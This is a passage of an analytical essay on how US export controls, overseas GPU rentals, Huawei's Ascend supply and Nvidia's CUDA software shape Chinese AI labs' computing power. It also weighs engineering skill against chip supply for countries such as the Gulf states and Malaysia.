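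### Skilled labs that are short of chips

Chinese labs make up for part of the chip shortage by renting Nvidia GPUs abroad. Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI computing power from such rentals, according to an analyst at Hutong Research quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance and Alibaba are seeking similar deals, China Money Network reports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms would have access to the equivalent of one million H100s abroad by the end of 2026, and 2.8 million a year later. The 2026 figure is more than Huawei will produce that year.

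Moonshot AI, the Beijing lab that made Kimi K3, is the clearest case of a skilled organisation held back by chip supply. The US government says Moonshot bought Nvidia's Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models (Ferreira 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In early November the company was reportedly looking for more Nvidia capacity in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

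On 19 November a new American rule restricted rentals of overseas computing power. A week later *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, reported, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot thought the interval between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely. If computing power alone sets Moonshot's pace, rented chips do at least half of its computing. To keep to its old schedule, the company would have to double the output of its remaining chips, and engineers good enough to train Kimi K3 have probably already made most of the easy efficiency gains.

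The same calculation gives a less severe result for Chinese firms as a whole. A firm that loses 30% of its computing power needs to get 1.43 times as much from the rest to compensate, for example by raising MFU from 30% to 43%. A firm with poorly tuned code could do that, but one already at 40% would need to reach 57%, far above any training figure quoted here.

Other Chinese companies also describe the chip shortage as their main problem:

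- Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the next generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said a day later that the company might cut its long-term target for building data centres.
- DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips, according to an analyst at Maybank. The same analyst says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is already running at 98% of capacity.
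- Yan Junjie, the founder of the Shanghai lab MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 in December and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it, as Chi and Xu report.

Executives have an interest in blaming chips, because a shortage reflects less badly on them than a weak engineering team. Firms that want Washington to relax its export rules also have a reason to stress the harm those rules do. Their spending is better evidence than their remarks, since a company that thought its engineers were the main problem would probably not lease 100,000 GPUs.

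Skill still lets these labs get more from their chips. Yan said that M4 was 55 times as efficient overall as MiniMax's system had been two months earlier, mainly because its sparse attention uses only about 0.2% of the data. The claimed gain is larger than the 25-fold hardware gap, but it is relative to MiniMax's own earlier system and has no published method. Z.ai, which lacked the computing power for a model of about three trillion parameters, released a 750-billion-parameter model that it says matches models of two to three trillion.

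Z.ai's larger model, GLM-5.5, was late before the new rule could have had much effect, though the Business Times reports that the rule could push the launch into 2027. A Reuters source attributed part of the delay to American safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Some of the apparent chip shortage may therefore be a shortage of other labs' output, which neither more GPUs nor better kernels would replace.

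### What market shares show about software

Before the export controls, Nvidia held about 90% of China's AI chip market, according to Blablová and Rahman. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50% in May 2025, and Hutong Research estimates 55% for the whole year. Li reported that domestic chips held more than half of the market by July 2026, but that Nvidia still led in frontier training. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend alone was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026).

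These shares exclude the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, where they do some of their most demanding training. They may also be based on the number of chips rather than computing power, in which case a slow chip counts as much as a fast one.

CUDA is one reason Nvidia kept frontier training while losing the market as a whole. A B300 is also about seven times as fast on paper as an Ascend 950, and a large run on fewer, faster chips spends less time exchanging data. A lab would prefer the B300 for training even if the two software stacks were equally good.

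Nvidia's workstation chips are a better comparison because their hardware is closer to Huawei's. According to Epoch AI, the RTX Pro 6000 has about the same peak speed and memory bandwidth as the Ascend 950PR. Chinese companies' large orders for related Nvidia models therefore suggest that they value Nvidia's CUDA software itself. This isn't conclusive, though, because Huawei can't make enough chips to offer them an alternative. A better test would be which chip they chose when both were in stock at similar prices.

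Some large Chinese companies have now pre-trained models without CUDA. ByteDance says it pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on domestic chips, and Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips for LongCat-2.0, according to Chi and Xu. Staff at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design arm, say that software was the main obstacle to adopting Ascend but that this has changed in the last 18 months. They have an interest in selling Ascend, but the recent models support their claim. Software still affects which chips are used for which jobs and adds to the cost of switching, but it no longer seems enough to keep a strong Chinese lab on Nvidia if the lab can get enough other chips.

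### Does selling chips keep rivals weak?

The dispute over export controls depends largely on how strong CUDA's hold on developers is. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that selling chips abroad keeps developers on CUDA. He says a ban forces them to write software for other chips and gives the makers of those chips money to improve. China Money Network reports that he warned that controls encourage Chinese alternatives that could compete with Nvidia.

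Supporters of controls answer that a chip adds computing power as soon as it is switched on, while any benefit from loyalty to CUDA comes years later. They add that Beijing promotes domestic chips whether or not America sells its own. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that Huawei is falling further behind because of the controls. It estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and projects that they will be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

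An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory. In November 2026, Chinese firms were waiting for 600,000 H200s. Delivering them in a single shipment would add as much computing power as about eight months of Huawei's production.

Huang's argument that Nvidia's sales in China take revenue from Huawei is weak while Chinese chips are scarce. An Nvidia chip takes revenue from Huawei only if the buyer would otherwise have bought an Ascend. Chinese demand in 2026 exceeds domestic supply by at least 1.5 million chips, so Nvidia could sell a million or more without taking many sales from Huawei. His argument would be stronger if domestic supply caught up with demand.

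His argument about software holds up better. Engineers who have Nvidia GPUs use them for their hardest work, as DeepSeek did when it gave up training on Ascend in 2025, so problems that appear only in such work remain unsolved on Ascend. Export controls move more of this work to Huawei's chips, but Epoch AI's researchers think the resulting improvement has barely begun and CANN is still years behind CUDA.

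Chinese chip production has grown during the period of controls. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a correlation between tighter American controls and faster Chinese chip development. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, and its output of all Ascend models was about 800,000 in 2025. However, much of that growth depended on foreign parts. The Ascend 910C contained processor dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korean makers, which Huawei obtained through a shell company, stockpiling and smuggling.

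Export controls affect Huawei in two ways that the argument tends to treat as one. A ban on finished chips raises demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while bans on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many it can build. Those production limits are the reason the ban on finished chips hasn't yet produced a large rival, so Huawei's slow growth is weak evidence of what a ban on finished chips would do by itself.

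### The H200 and the limits of permission

American policy on Nvidia's weaker chips has changed several times since 2025. That April, the government began to require a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July, after Huang lobbied President Trump, Nvidia announced that it would get licences. By September, China's internet regulator had told leading technology firms to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*.

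The Trump administration then went further and eased exports of the faster H200. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, published its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) on 15 January. Officials previously presumed that they would refuse a licence, but now they decide case by case. According to *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, guard against remote access by unapproved users, and certify that American buyers have enough chips. Trump also imposed a 25% duty on such chips.

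Few H200s reached Chinese buyers. Nvidia said in its second-quarter results that these shipments made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Kok and colleagues, citing Reuters, write that Beijing withheld approval for 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, and that Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China despite having some American licences.

Chinese officials turned away a large amount of computing power during a shortage, and their own companies describe the resulting harm as severe. This supports the claim that Beijing would favour domestic chips even without export controls. The goal also predates the controls, since a 2017 national plan already listed hardware as a weakness.

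The order of events also gives Huang some support. ServerNews, relaying The Register, suggests that the 2025 ban on the H20 alarmed Beijing, which then pushed firms towards Chinese chips, so permission for the H200 came too late. Xu said that Ascend chips are slower than imported ones but that their supply is guaranteed. A buyer who has seen American rules reverse twice in a year might reasonably accept slower chips in return for that guarantee. Steady sales from the start might have kept more Chinese firms on Nvidia, but nobody can test this now, and the 2017 plan suggests that Beijing would eventually have tried to replace Nvidia's chips.

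### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American controls mostly restricted where chips could go and who could buy them. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), a legal note, explains guidance of 31 May under which exporters need a licence to supply subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world. A Chinese lab could still rent time on GPUs that a Malaysian company owned.

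The rule of 19 November closes much of this route. Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide companies headquartered in China with "significant" computing power from advanced American chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) says the purpose is to stop firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

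At least two of Nvidia's server partners responded within days by suspending deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, according to Kok and colleagues. It is too early to see any effect on models.

The new rule is a better test of Huang's argument than the H200 episode, because this time Washington, not Beijing, is cutting off Chinese labs that want to stay on Nvidia. If he is right, more of them will train on Ascend and publish the software they write for it. Supporters of controls expect Chinese releases to slow, with too few domestic chips to make up the loss. Both could happen, with slower releases in 2027 and better Ascend software by the end of the decade. Policymakers would then have to weigh the delay now against a stronger competitor later.

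DeepSeek published its Ascend kernel tools in September, before the rule existed, so a general increase in Ascend software after November wouldn't prove that the rule caused it. Moonshot would be a more informative case because it depends on rented Nvidia chips. If Moonshot trained its next model on Ascend, that would be strong evidence that controls push labs away from CUDA.

Huawei has hardly begun to take Nvidia's customers in other countries, which is the last step of Huang's argument. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put foreign sales on hold. Xu said the company was supplying only a few customers abroad and would put Chinese buyers first, although it has since opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to foreign users. As long as memory limits Huawei's production, every chip it sells abroad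 is one fewer for a Chinese lab. By the same reasoning, controls on memory protect Nvidia's foreign markets better than sales of H200s would.

### Countries with chips and few experienced teams

Skill may be the tighter limit for a country with money, Nvidia chips and few engineers who have run large jobs. The United States has allowed the Gulf companies G42 and Humain to buy 35,000 chips each, which would cost each company $1.4 billion at Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a B300.

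In the invented example of two organisations with identical chips, the newcomer gets 8.4% of its cluster's peak speed and the expert team gets 36%. The newcomer could match the experts by buying 115,000 more chips for $4.6 billion. It could instead hire 100 skilled engineers at $300,000 a year each, which would cost $150 million over five years. Even if the engineers closed only a tenth of the gap, they would add as much computation as $460 million worth of chips.

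Moonshot has already tuned its code, so the same hundred engineers would help it far less, and it can't buy more GPUs if the law forbids the sale. The two kinds of organisation would therefore spend extra money differently.

The calculation leaves out how hard such engineers are to find and how long they take to become useful. The result would change little if salaries were well above $300,000, but it would change a lot if there were no candidates to hire.

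Where skill is the tighter limit, it probably doesn't stay so for long. On a familiar software stack, the skill gap can close within a year or two with help from Nvidia's engineers, as the Apertus project suggests, although its supercomputing centre already had experience with large machines. Huawei's memory shortage could last until 2030. A government planning for five years might therefore treat skill as its first limit and chips, electricity or customers as later ones.

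Public evidence on such countries is thin, and the number of chips in a country is a poor measure of local skill. Malaysia, for example, has many Nvidia GPUs, but foreign companies use a large share of them. Since the November rule, Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7% in a few weeks, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. If local labs could have used the capacity profitably, the owners would have had less need to look abroad. But American clients may pay more, and few countries of Malaysia's size have labs that need tens of thousands of GPUs.

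The rule may also make chips harder to get in some of these countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying users whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore build a cluster in Johor more easily than a Malaysian university can. The company will bring its own experienced operators, so the cluster should run well, but Malaysian engineers will learn to run one only if the company hires and trains them.
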